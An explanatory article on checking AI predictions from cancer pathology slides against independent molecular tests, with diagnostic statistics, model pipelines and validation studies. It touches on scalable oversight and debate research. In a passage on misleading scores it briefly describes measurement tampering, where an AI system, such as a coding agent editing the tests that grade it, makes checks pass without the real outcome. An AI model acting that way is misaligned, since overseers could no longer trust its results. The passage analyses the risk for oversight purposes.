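# Independent measurements as a check on AI predictions that people cannot verify by inspection

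## What does it mean to check a prediction with a separate measurement?

People can check many AI predictions by looking. If a program labels a photograph "dog", anyone who can see the photograph can tell whether the label is right. Other predictions rest on patterns that people cannot reliably see. To check one of these, researchers have to determine the same fact by a different process and compare the two answers. The best-studied examples come from cancer pathology.

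After a surgeon removes a colon tumour, the laboratory cuts a very thin slice, stains it with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and mounts it on glass. This is an H&E slide, the routine preparation that pathologists examine under the microscope. A scanner then turns the slide into a digital image. *Deepath-MSI* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that gives each such image a score and classes the tumour as having microsatellite instability (MSI) if the score is above 0.4. No pathologist can confirm that classification by eye. Unstable tumours often contain crowds of immune cells or pools of mucus, but these are only hints, and a definite answer requires a laboratory test, as *Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes. A DNA test on the same tumour can provide that answer.

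Microsatellites are stretches of DNA in which a short sequence of letters repeats. Cells are prone to adding or dropping a repeat when they copy these stretches, and a repair system built around four proteins normally fixes the errors. A tumour that has lost this system has mismatch repair deficiency (dMMR), which causes the lengths of its microsatellites to change. This change is called microsatellite instability (MSI).

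Laboratories can test a tumour for either microsatellite instability (MSI) or deficient mismatch repair (dMMR), as Evrard, Tachon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Microsatellite Instability*. To find MSI, they copy five marker sequences from the tumour's DNA, sort the copies by length, and call the tumour unstable if at least three of the five differ from their normal length. To find dMMR, they apply antibodies that stain the four repair proteins and check whether any are missing from the nuclei of the tumour cells. Healthy cells in the same section should take up the stain, which shows that the staining worked. The two tests disagree in 3% to 10% of cases. About 15% of colorectal cancers have dMMR, and doctors want to identify them because advanced tumours of this kind often respond to immunotherapy.

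The same approach extends to other targets. Sequencing the tumour can check a predicted mutation, which is a change in the DNA sequence of a gene. A survival outcome is how long a patient lives after diagnosis or treatment, or how long the cancer takes to return. A prediction of survival can only be checked later, against what happens to the patient. *Novel AI Model Accurately Detects Key Gene Mutations and Predicts Biomarkers* (2026), a publisher's announcement, describes a single model by Chaurasia and colleagues that predicts both mutations and survival outcomes from H&E slides of 32 solid cancers.

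### Inspecting, weighing arguments, measuring

An oncologist who doubts the network's answer about the colon tumour can inspect the slide herself, or ask for reasons and weigh them. She can also send tissue to the molecular laboratory to have the same fact measured by a different method.

Inspection is the default check for most AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, has people rate a model's outputs and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that this depends on the raters being able to judge whether an output is correct or valuable. The research field of scalable oversight studies what to do when they cannot. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two slightly different definitions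 of the field, one from Amodei and colleagues (2016) about making good use of scarce human supervision, and one from Bowman and colleagues (2022) about supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The oncologist has a small version of the problem Bowman and colleagues describe, because she has plenty of time to look at the slide but cannot get the answer by looking.

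Much of the field's work is about weighing arguments. In debate, its best-known proposal, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a person or a weaker model, who picks the winner. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the judge assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in several experiments, judges did better in debates than when they heard from a single AI adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that comparison is too easy, since it only shows that hearing both sides beats hearing only the wrong side half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

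Debate has a more basic difficulty with the slide. The theory behind it assumes that the AI's advantage is computational. Solving a large logic puzzle may be very hard, but a weak judge can check a given solution line by line. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that an AI's advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that it has learned and people have not. That fits the colon tumour well. The network has learned from many labelled slides which tissue patterns go with broken DNA repair, and it has no solution for a judge to check. One debater could point to the crowds of immune cells, and the other could reply that stable tumours sometimes have them too. A judge who does not know how often each is true has no basis for choosing between them.

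Lechner and colleagues also show that a judge's wrong verdicts can lead to many more mistakes by debaters who have to learn from them. For any constant d above 1, there are debate problems where the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the label after each guess, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly.

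Checking a prediction by measurement requires much less of the overseer than assessing the reasoning behind it. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Sorting DNA fragments by length meets that requirement because the result does not depend on the technician knowing anything about the network. Debate research also relies on a kind of measurement, because its experiments use questions whose answers the researchers already know. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that methods that do well in such experiments may work only where ground truth is available.

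A separate measurement can still involve human inspection. The largest test of Deepath-MSI compared its predictions with antibody staining, which a pathologist reads by eye. The stain shows whether a protein is missing, which the pathologist cannot see on the H&E slide.

### Scoring the agreement

That test covered 2,236 colorectal tumours, collected consecutively at one Shanghai hospital. The staining served as the reference test, meaning the measurement that researchers take as the correct answer when they score a prediction. Feng and colleagues report rates, from which these counts follow:

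| | Staining: repair deficient | Staining: repair intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flags the tumour | 105 | 198 | 303 |
| Network clears the tumour | 6 | 1,927 | 1,933 |
| Total | 111 | 2,125 | 2,236 |

(Their diagram of a proposed clinical workflow has 322 flagged tumours, which does not fit the rates.)

Sensitivity is the share of deficient tumours that the test flags, 105 of 111, or 94.6%. Specificity is the share of intact tumours that it clears, 1,927 of 2,125, or 90.7%. Both give the chance of a test result given the tumour's true status. A doctor who has the result needs the chance that it is correct, which is its predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged tumours that are deficient, 105 of 303, or 34.7%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared tumours that are intact, 1,927 of 1,933, or 99.7%.

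So about two thirds of the network's alarms were false, even though sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%. The reason is that deficient tumours were rare. With s for sensitivity, c for specificity and π for the share of tumours that are deficient,

positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

In the hospital series, π was 5%. In an earlier test set, 201 of 1,234 tumours had MSI, so π was 16%. Sensitivity and specificity were almost the same as in the hospital series, but the positive predictive value was 69%. A predictive value therefore applies to another group of patients only if the condition is about equally common in both groups. Plain accuracy is even less informative. The network classified 90.9% of the hospital's tumours correctly, but labelling every tumour as free of MSI would have been correct for 95% of them.

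All these figures depend on where the threshold is set, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deepath-MSI reached 0.978 in the hospital series. For mutations in the tumour-suppressing gene TP53, the model by Chaurasia and colleagues reached 0.766 on 1,729 slides it had not trained on, which means it ranked a mutated tumour above an unmutated one about 77 times in 100.

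### Four conditions for an independent channel

Every number in the table is calculated as if the antibody stain were the truth. That is reasonable if the stain is an independent channel, which here means a second way of finding out the truth that meets four conditions. The term and the list of conditions are a working definition, not a standard one.

1. Response: the result of the measurement changes when the target fact changes.
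2. Independent errors: once the truth is fixed, the model's mistakes carry no information about the measurement's mistakes.
3. Isolation: the model can neither see the measurement nor affect it.
4. Coverage: the measurement reaches the cases in which people will rely on the model.

A measurement must also respond to what is being predicted, which rules out useless measurements such as a coin toss. The toss has errors that are independent of the network's, and the network cannot influence it, but its result does not depend on DNA repair.

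In symbols, the condition on errors is

P(M, Ŷ | Y) = P(M | Y) × P(Ŷ | Y).

Y is a tumour's true state, say 1 for unstable and 0 for stable. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's prediction, and M is the measurement result. P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of seeing a particular pair of results among tumours with the same true state. The right side multiplies the two separate probabilities, as one does for two dice. Y has to be fixed because M and Ŷ should be strongly correlated across all tumours, since both should follow the truth. The formula means that nothing else links them.

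Suppose that 1,000 tumours are unstable and that the network and the DNA test each miss 10% of them. Assume, for simplicity, that the DNA test never raises a false alarm. If the misses are independent, the DNA test finds 900 tumours and the network flags 810 of those, so the network's measured sensitivity is 90%, which is correct. If both miss the same 100 tumours, the DNA test again finds 900, but the network flags all of them and its measured sensitivity is 100%. A researcher who sees that 100% cannot tell from the comparison alone whether the network detects every unstable tumour or misses the same ones as the test.

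Real pairs of tests probably satisfy the formula only roughly, because some samples are hard for both tests. Evrard and colleagues advise taking DNA from an area with more than 20% tumour cells, since the DNA test can otherwise miss instability. In the Shanghai series, the network caught only two of the four deficient samples among those with the least tumour tissue. Four samples give a hint at most, but poor tissue is an obvious reason two quite different methods might fail on the same sample.

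Isolation is listed separately from the condition on overlapping errors because the two call for different evidence, even though a network that could see the DNA result and copy it would also violate the formula. Researchers can estimate how far errors overlap from past data, if they have some third source of truth. To judge isolation, they need to know whether the system could reach the measurement. They can't establish this from past data, because a system that has never used its access might start to.

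Coverage is the condition that published results most easily leave in doubt. Feng and colleagues tested only surgical specimens. They cite an earlier study by Echle and colleagues where a model's AUROC was 0.96 on surgical specimens and 0.78 on biopsies, the small samples that doctors take before an operation. Comparing the network with the antibody stain on surgical specimens does not show how well the network does on biopsies, however good the stain is.

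### Older versions of the idea

Psychologists had the same problem measuring traits such as honesty. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished reliability, the agreement between very similar methods, from validity, the agreement between very different ones. In one of their examples, a study from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the word-association test. The ratings seem to have reflected the rating method much more than courtesy. Campbell and Fiske also noted that independence between methods is a matter of degree, which applies to tissue tests too.

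Convergent validation is agreement between different methods that aim to measure the same thing. Discriminant validation requires that a measure not agree too closely with things it is supposed to differ from. The Shanghai data show why agreement alone is not enough. Repair-deficient tumours are more common on the right side of the colon (13.5% of tumours) than on the left (3.8%). The network wrongly flagged about 20% of the intact tumours on the right as repair-deficient, and about 7% of those on the left. Its agreement with the stain is good convergent evidence, but the higher false-positive rate on the right raises a discriminant concern: part of the score may reflect how right-sided tumours look, regardless of whether their DNA repair is intact.

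The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea beyond psychology. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of reaching it. If each of m independent methods fails with probability p, all of them fail together with probability p to the power m, so two methods that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong only 1% of the time. This holds only if the failures are independent, and Wimsatt regards false independence as the most striking way for such reasoning to go wrong. His case study comes from evolutionary biology. Twelve mathematical models, by biologists of differing views, nearly all implied that natural selection between groups of organisms should rarely matter, but the biologist Michael Wade then found in experiments on flour beetles that it could matter a lot. All twelve models made at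 least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, each of which on its own weakened group selection. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, notes that Bayesian philosophers usually express the required diversity of methods as probabilistic independence, and the formula above is one version of this.

### How a good score can mislead

A model can get results like those in the Shanghai table without detecting what it seems to detect. In confounding, a third factor linked to both the input and the target lets a model score well without detecting the target itself. This breaks coverage, because the test contains too few cases in which the factor or the target occurs without the other, and it also breaks the independence of errors if the same factor affects the measurement. In leakage, information about the test answers reaches the model by a route that will not exist in real use, which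 breaks isolation. In measurement tampering, an AI system makes the measurements look good without producing the outcome that people set them up to detect, which breaks isolation and eventually response.

There is little risk that a network making predictions from tumour slides will tamper with the measurement used to check them, because the tumour's DNA sits in a block of paraffin wax and nothing the network outputs can alter it. A coding agent with permission to edit the tests that grade its code, however, could tamper with its check.

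## How does a model read a mutation from a slide, and can a pathologist do the same?

Deepath-MSI scores a colon tumour in steps that most recent slide-reading models share. Software cuts the scanned slide into small tiles, one network turns each tile into a list of numbers, and a much smaller network combines the lists into a single probability. The cutting is necessary because the images can be up to 100,000 pixels on each side (Couture, 2022, *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*).

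### From slide to probability

*Artificial intelligence-based classification of Spitz tumors* (Lucassen, Romers and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. Spitz tumours are mostly benign skin growths that can look a lot like melanoma under the microscope. The software finds the tissue on each scan and cuts it into square tiles about a tenth of a millimetre across (224 by 224 pixels). It discards tiles that are almost all background or have pen marks. If a tumour still has more than 25,000 tiles, the software uses random subsets of 25,000.

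Each tile then passes through UNI, a pathology foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on many unlabelled slides so that other researchers could reuse its image features. UNI reduces the tile's 150,528 colour values to a feature vector of 1,024 numbers, and tiles that look alike get similar vectors. A combination of these numbers may track immune cells or mucus, though no single number stands for either, and other combinations may track the hospital that prepared the slide. Before such models existed, researchers mostly used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Couture describes a comparison by Saillard and colleagues in which features learned from unlabelled slides consistently gave better MSI predictions than ImageNet features, especially on a new group of patients.

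The next step is to get one answer out of thousands of vectors. A plain average is the simplest way, but a few informative tiles can get lost among thousands of uninformative ones. Using only the highest-scoring tile makes the answer depend on one spot. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average in which the network learns the weights, and Couture reports that this has become the most common choice. If a slide has n tiles with vectors h₁ to hₙ, the vector for the whole slide is

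z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ.

The attention weight of tile k is

aₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), where sₖ = wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ).

Training adjusts the numbers in the matrix V and the vector w. V mixes the tile's features, tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1, and w combines the results into one raw score, sₖ. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. For example, three tiles with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

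A last layer turns z into a probability. In the simplest case,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c·z + b))),

where training also sets c and b. Shuffling the tiles changes nothing in these formulas, so this kind of network has no information about where one tile lay in relation to another.

### One label per patient

Each patient in the training set has one label from a molecular test. If the test was positive for instability, the training program computes a penalty of −log p, and if it was negative, the penalty is −log(1 − p). For an unstable tumour, p = 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61 and p = 0.9 gives 0.11. The program then adjusts V, w, c and b slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over all the patients many times.

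No one marks where the mutation is on the slide, and usually no one could. A pathologist can outline a gland or count dividing cells but, as Couture points out, typically cannot tell which regions of a tumour go with a mutation. Training with labels for whole slides but not for tiles is a form of multiple-instance learning. In the textbook version, a slide is positive if at least one of its tiles is positive. That suits a search for a small metastasis, where one tile of tumour is enough. It suits MSI less well, because no single tile is decisive, but a weighted average can combine weak signs from many tiles.

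Some proteins are an exception, because antibodies can show where they are. Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021), in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, studied three proteins that guide breast cancer treatment. They stained sections with H&E, scanned them, washed out the dyes and stained the same sections again with antibodies. Pathologists could then label regions of the H&E image by looking at the matching antibody image, so even these labels came from a separate measurement. For the oestrogen receptor, the network told positive tumour tiles from all other tiles with an AUROC of 0.939. That figure overstates how well it recognised receptor status, since many of the other tiles contained no tumour. On whole slides the AUROC was 0.86 for the oestrogen receptor and only 0.60 for HER2, another of the three proteins.

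### Why some mutations leave visible traces

A light microscope cannot show a changed letter of DNA, but it can show how the tissue grew and which other cells moved into it. For MSI, biologists can explain much of how the DNA fault changes the tissue's appearance. *Role of AI and digital pathology for colorectal immuno-oncology* (Bilal, Nimir and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. A tumour that cannot repair copying errors collects mutations all over its genome. Some of these mutations alter proteins, and a small proportion produce neoantigens, altered protein fragments on the cell surface that the immune system can recognise as foreign. With so many mutations, an unstable tumour is more likely to have neoantigens, and T cells crowd into it. Besides mucus, *Deep Learning of Histopathological Features for the Prediction of Tumour Molecular Genetics* lists poor differentiation as a sign,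 which means that the tumour cells no longer form orderly glands like those of the normal bowel.

Many other mutations may have no such visible effects. According to *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a tissue slide reflects the downstream consequences of cancer signalling, how specialised the cells are, and how they interact with the surrounding tissue. If a mutation changes none of these visibly, more training slides will not help. Two mutations with the same downstream effects would also be hard to tell apart. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* describes predictions of MSI and BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer as good enough for clinical use, but not predictions of KRAS, NRAS and PIK3CA mutations. This would have been hard to guess from biology alone, since BRAF acts in the same growth pathway as KRAS and NRAS.

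### The first demonstrations

According to *AI-Driven Digital Pathology*, researchers usually trained an ordinary image-recognition network directly on tiles before foundation models. Coudray, Ocampo and colleagues (2018) did this in *Classification and Mutation Prediction from Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Histopathology Images* for ten genes often mutated in lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer. They labelled every tile of a tumour with the patient's results for all ten genes, as if each tile had been sequenced, and averaged the network's predictions over the slide.

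On 62 slides that the network had not trained on, the AUROC for six of the genes was between 0.733 (KRAS) and 0.856 (STK11). For the other four it was between 0.640 and 0.675, and three of those had 95% confidence intervals that included 0.5, which is chance. Even the higher estimates were imprecise. The AUROC for EGFR, which matters for treatment, was 0.826, with an interval from 0.628 to 0.979. About 12% of the patients in the database had an EGFR mutation. At that rate, only seven or eight of the 62 slides would have one.

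Coudray and colleagues also tested the EGFR prediction on 63 slides from their own hospital, where the AUROC was 0.687 (0.554 to 0.811). Only 22 of these slides had labels from sequencing. The rest were labelled using antibody stains, which recognise only the two most common EGFR mutations and have low sensitivity. On the sequenced tumours the AUROC was 0.750 (0.500 to 0.966). Coudray and colleagues attributed most of the gap between that figure and the original 0.826 to tissue preparation, because the training slides came from frozen tissue and the hospital's from tissue preserved in formalin and wax. They did not work out which features the network was using, but a version trained at a quarter of the magnification did no better than chance on EGFR, so the network probably relied on fine detail. The network also failed to detect changes in the gene ALK, even though pathologists have described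 typical growth patterns for tumours that have them. A network may therefore not learn to use known visible signs, especially when the mutation is rare.

The first prediction of MSI came a year later. In *Deep learning can predict microsatellite instability directly from histology in gastrointestinal cancer*, Kather, Pearson and colleagues (2019) trained a network on slides from 260 colorectal cancer patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public American collection. They tested it on 378 patients from more than 20 clinics in south-west Germany. The AUROC was 0.84 (0.72 to 0.92).

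The model depends heavily on pooling tiles, because a single tile's score is weak evidence about a tumour. In test patients from the public collection, tiles from unstable tumours had a median score of 0.61 and tiles from stable tumours 0.29, but the ranges overlapped, running from 0.12 to 0.82 and from 0.08 to 0.57. When Kather and colleagues imitated small biopsies by using fewer tiles, accuracy stopped improving at about 100 tiles, and they concluded that biopsies would be large enough. Echle and colleagues later found an AUROC of 0.78 on real biopsies, which suggests that biopsies differ from surgical specimens in more than size.

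Kather and colleagues trained a separate network on stomach cancer patients, about 80% of whom were not Asian. It reached 0.81 on held-out patients from the same collection but 0.69 (0.52 to 0.82) on 185 patients from Yokohama. Stomach cancer in Asian patients tends to look different under the microscope, so the network may have learned visual signs of MSI that are less common in those patients.

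### Pathologists with the same slides

Yamashita, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning model for the prediction of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer*, compared a network directly with pathologists. They trained the network, MSINet, on 100 slides from Stanford, half of them from unstable tumours. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 (0.771 to 1.000) on 15 further Stanford slides and 0.779 (0.720 to 0.838) on 484 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. At a threshold that favoured sensitivity, it flagged 76.0% of the unstable tumours in the larger set and correctly classed 66.6% of the stable ones as stable. Its negative predictive value was 93.7%, which is high partly because 402 of the 479 patients had stable tumours. Classing every tumour as stable would have been right 84% of the time.

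To compare MSINet with pathologists, Yamashita and colleagues drew 40 slides at random from the outside set, 20 unstable and 20 stable, and had five gastrointestinal pathologists judge them. MSINet's AUROC on these slides was 0.865 (0.735 to 0.995), and the pathologists' mean was 0.605 (0.453 to 0.757).

The pathologists' interval includes 0.5, so they may have done no better than guessing. The two intervals overlap slightly, but that is weak evidence against a real difference, since everyone judged the same slides. A bigger problem is that MSINet did better on these 40 slides than on the full outside set. That could be luck in such a small sample, or it could be because all 40 were scanned at the same magnification as MSINet's training slides, while the full set included other magnifications. The study supports the claim that these five pathologists ranked these slides less well than the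 network did. It is much weaker evidence about what pathologists could learn to do, because MSINet had trained on 100 slides labeled with the answers, whereas pathologists normally leave this question to the laboratory.

In brain tumours, pathologists did at least as well as the model. Liechty, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning can aid in prediction of IDH mutation*, asked two neuropathologists to estimate from H&E slides whether gliomas, a type of brain tumour, had a mutation in the IDH genes. On 174 slides from 141 patients, they report an AUROC of 0.901 for the human readers and 0.881 for the best network. They had expected specialists who see many gliomas to be good at this. One likely reason is that these specialists routinely find out the IDH status of the tumours they examine, so they can learn from feedback. The IDH test is still needed, since *Interpretable artificial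 intelligence based determination of glioma IDH mutation status* describes routine visual assessment as insufficient to determine IDH status.

Averaging the better neuropathologist's estimates with the network's raised the AUROC to 0.921, almost the same as the two neuropathologists' combined 0.920. So the network was about as useful as a second specialist. But neither provides an independent check, because both work from the same image, which can mislead them both. In one IDH-mutated tumour, an area of strikingly irregular nuclei led the network and the neuropathologists to the same wrong answer. If the neuropathologists had been the only check on the network, their agreement would have been taken as confirmation of that answer.

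The most recent comparison is by Lucassen and colleagues. Their network had to sort Spitz tumours into four groups by the genetic change behind them, and was right for 55% of the test tumours (46% to 64%). Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and always naming the largest group would be right about 30% of the time. Four pathologists with at least five years' experience in skin pathology judged a sample of 100 cases, which also included melanomas. The network did better than each of the four, but most of the individual differences were not statistically significant. The pathologists named a genetic group only for tumours they had first recognised as Spitz tumours, so each comparison used a different, smaller set of cases.

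### What a heatmap shows

Since people cannot check the prediction by eye, developers often add a picture meant to explain it. An attention heatmap colours each tile by its weight aₖ, so the tiles with the most influence on z stand out. Ilse and colleagues hoped this would help doctors find the regions behind a diagnosis, but they called the weights only a proxy for tile scores. With the simple last layer above, tile k adds aₖ(c·hₖ) to the sum that determines p, and the heatmap leaves out the second factor. Because that factor can be negative, a bright tile may have pushed the answer towards "stable". The weights also sum to 1 on every slide, so some tiles will always get the most weight, even when none contains any evidence.

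Other heatmaps colour each tile by its own predicted probability, which avoids both problems. In maps of this kind by Kather and colleagues, tiles with high MSI scores overlapped with poorly differentiated areas and areas rich in immune cells, as a pathologist would expect. They also compared the share of high-scoring tiles in each tumour with measurements of gene activity. In stomach cancer, that share rose with the activity of genes typical of immune cells. This is good evidence that the score reflects something biological rather than an artefact such as pen marks on the glass.

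A heatmap that points to immune cells is much weaker evidence about any one patient. The doctor wants to know whether this tumour's DNA repair has failed, and stable tumours can have areas rich in immune cells too. The heatmap could therefore look as convincing for one of Deepath-MSI's many false alarms as for a correct one.

Heatmaps are better at exposing faults. In one glioma, Liechty and colleagues found that their network had correctly scored the tumour as IDH-mutated, but large areas of nearly normal brain had shifted the slide's overall score towards unmutated. In another, the network had given high mutation scores to normal brain where tissue processing or swelling had left white gaps around the cells.

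But a correct prediction can have an odd-looking heatmap. In a third glioma, both neuropathologists concluded from a large area of dead tissue that there was no IDH mutation, while the network correctly predicted one from other parts of the slide. If they had used the heatmap to decide whether to trust the network, they might well have overruled a correct answer. People judge whether a heatmap is plausible with the same knowledge they use to judge the slide, so they can make the same mistakes.

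Checking the map itself requires a separate measurement for each region. Gamble and colleagues could do this with their antibody stains, and the network's predictions were patchy where the staining was patchy. Sequencing usually gives one result for a whole sample. Coudray and colleagues show a lung tumour in which about a quarter of the copies of STK11 carried a mutation, and their heatmap highlights two large regions for it. The sequencing result is consistent with the heatmap, but it contains no locations, so it cannot confirm that those are the right regions. Coudray and colleagues suggest checking this with laser capture microdissection, a technique for cutting selected cells out of a section. A laboratory could then sequence the highlighted cells and the remaining tumour cells separately.

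## How are mutation and MSI predictions checked against molecular tests?

Checking a prediction is easier than checking a heatmap because it takes only one laboratory result per tumour, and hospitals already have these results for many thousands of patients. Most studies therefore compare a model's predictions with existing results. A good score is stronger or weaker evidence depending on which patients the researchers used and which choices they settled before seeing the laboratory results.

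The weakest common design is cross-validation, which tests a model on patients from the same collection that supplied its training data. External validation uses patients from other institutions. Blinded validation with a fixed threshold also prevents developers from fitting the model to the test answers. In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, but their doctors do not see its output.

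### New patients and new hospitals

In three-fold cross-validation, researchers divide their patients into three groups, train a network on two and test it on the third, and repeat this until each group has been the test group once. Memorising individual patients cannot raise the result, because each network is tested only on patients it did not train on. However, a network can still score higher by learning something peculiar to that collection of patients.

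Echle, Grabsch and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical-Grade Detection of Microsatellite Instability in Colorectal Tumors by Deep Learning*, gathered slides and test results for 8,836 colorectal tumours from Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and first trained a separate network on each of four collections. A network trained on German patients reached an AUROC of 0.92 on other German patients, while one trained on British patients reached 0.68 on the same German test group.

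They then pooled the four collections, totalling 6,406 patients, and got a cross-validated AUROC of 0.92. They tested the finished network on 771 surgical patients from Yorkshire, whom they had reserved for external validation. It reached 0.95, or 0.96 after they adjusted the colours of all the slides to a common standard. A network that relied mainly on quirks of the training collections should have done worse on these new patients.

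A single outside group can be unusually easy or hard, however. *Artificial intelligence for detection of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer* (Echle, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, 2022) used nine collections with 8,343 surgical patients, testing on each collection in turn after training on the other eight. Yorkshire again had the highest AUROC, 0.96. Seven others were between 0.85 and 0.93, but a collection from northern Israel reached only 0.74. Training and testing within the Israeli collection gave 0.70, so the move to a new place cannot fully explain the low score. The researchers found nothing unusual in the quality of the Israeli slides and suspected genetic differences between the patient populations.

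### Fixing the threshold

AUROC measures how well a model ranks tumours, but a laboratory needs a threshold that says which ones to test. Echle and colleagues first chose, for each of the nine collections, the threshold that gave 95% sensitivity in that collection. The network then correctly cleared 52.7% of all patients, and this is the source of the often-quoted claim that AI could spare about half of patients a molecular test. But choosing a threshold this way requires the MSI results of the very patients in the test. Echle and colleagues also tried two thresholds that do not, and their published counts add up as follows:

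| How they set the threshold | Patients correctly cleared | Unstable tumours missed, of 1,020 |
|---|---|---|
| Separately on each test collection | 52.7% | 54 |
| Average of the best thresholds in the other eight collections | 38.6% | 44 |
| 0.25 everywhere | 25.5% | 22 |

The averaged threshold worked very differently from place to place, though it looks like a reasonable compromise overall. In Yorkshire it cleared only 102 of 805 patients, whereas Yorkshire's own threshold cleared 618. The model ranked Yorkshire patients excellently, but its scores ran higher there than elsewhere, so a threshold from other hospitals flagged most patients. A threshold can also miss more cases than intended when it is used in a new place. In *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning*, Niehues, Quirke and colleagues (2023) chose a threshold to give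 95% sensitivity on British patients, and it gave 90.5% on German patients.

The main summary of the field, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of deep learning for MSI-H in colorectal cancer* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025), pooled 19 studies, all of which used stored slides. The networks had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86% in internal validation, and 93% and 71% in external validation. The differences were not statistically significant, but Li and colleagues took the lower specificity as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the networks had learned details that held only in their training data.

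Thresholds probably explain much of the difference. Ten of the 21 external data sets in that comparison come from the 2022 study by Echle and colleagues, and Li and colleagues used the counts for the averaged threshold. The pooled data therefore include a specificity of 15% for Yorkshire, despite its AUROC of 0.96. The pooled AUROC fell only from 0.94 internally to 0.92 externally. But thresholds can't explain why it fell from 0.84 to 0.71 in the smaller set of studies that scored single images instead of patients.

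### Keeping the answers from the developers

Even when they test a model on outside patients, developers who can see the molecular test results may try several versions and report the best. A blinded validation rules this out because the developers must commit to a model and a threshold before they see the results.

Saillard, Dubois and colleagues did this in *Blind validation of MSIntuit, an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*. MSIntuit, made by the French-American company Owkin, was the first tool of its kind approved for clinical use. It either classifies a tumour as stable or labels it "undetermined", in which case the laboratory tests it as usual. The developers trained it on American slides and tested it on 600 consecutive patients of a French pathology group, scanning every slide on two scanners. For each scanner, they set a threshold at which the tool flagged 29 of 30 tumours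 known to be unstable, then ran it on the other patients without knowing their MSI status.

Sensitivity was 97% (93% to 100%) on one scanner and 95% (90% to 98%) on the other, within or very near the target range of 93% to 97%. This is strong evidence that the calibration works, at least in this laboratory. Specificity was 46% and 47%, and the AUROC was about 0.87, well below the Yorkshire result. Calibration also takes work that the headline figures don't reflect. If 15% of tumours are unstable, a new laboratory has to test about 200 to find the 30 it needs.

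The largest blinded study, *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer* (Bass, Ntelemis and colleagues, 2025), evaluated PANProfiler Colorectal, made by the British company Panakeia, on 3,576 slides from 1,243 patients in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The software classifies each slide as stable, unstable or indeterminate. The people who ran it never saw the reference results, and researchers at the University of Leeds compared the two sets of results. The software gave a definite result for 86.6% of slides, and among those it agreed with the reference test on 92.5% of the unstable slides and 94.0% of the stable ones.

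These rates are higher than MSIntuit's partly because the software can decline to answer on hard slides. The published percentages imply that, of the 484 unstable slides, the software called 372 unstable, 30 stable and 82 indeterminate. They also imply that it called 161 stable slides unstable, so about 30% of its "unstable" answers were wrong. That would be acceptable in a screening tool, since the laboratory would test those patients anyway, but it is a serious problem for a tool that Bass and colleagues present as a diagnostic test that could replace laboratory testing.

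The study was also only partly external, because Bass and colleagues had set the thresholds for Leeds and Belfast on other patients from those places. They had too few Welsh slides to do this for Cardiff, where the software was right on only 32 of the 40 stable slides with a definite answer. Forty slides are too few to tell whether local calibration made the difference, but that explanation would fit what happened in Yorkshire.

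### What triage would do for 1,000 patients

Most of these tools are meant for triage, in which the model decides who gets the molecular test. In the cross-validation of 2020, Echle and colleagues found a specificity of 67% at 95% sensitivity. Suppose that a hospital applies a network with those rates to 1,000 patients, 15% of whom have unstable tumours:

| | Unstable | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
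| Network flags the tumour | 142.5 | 280.5 | 423 |
| Network clears the tumour | 7.5 | 569.5 | 577 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

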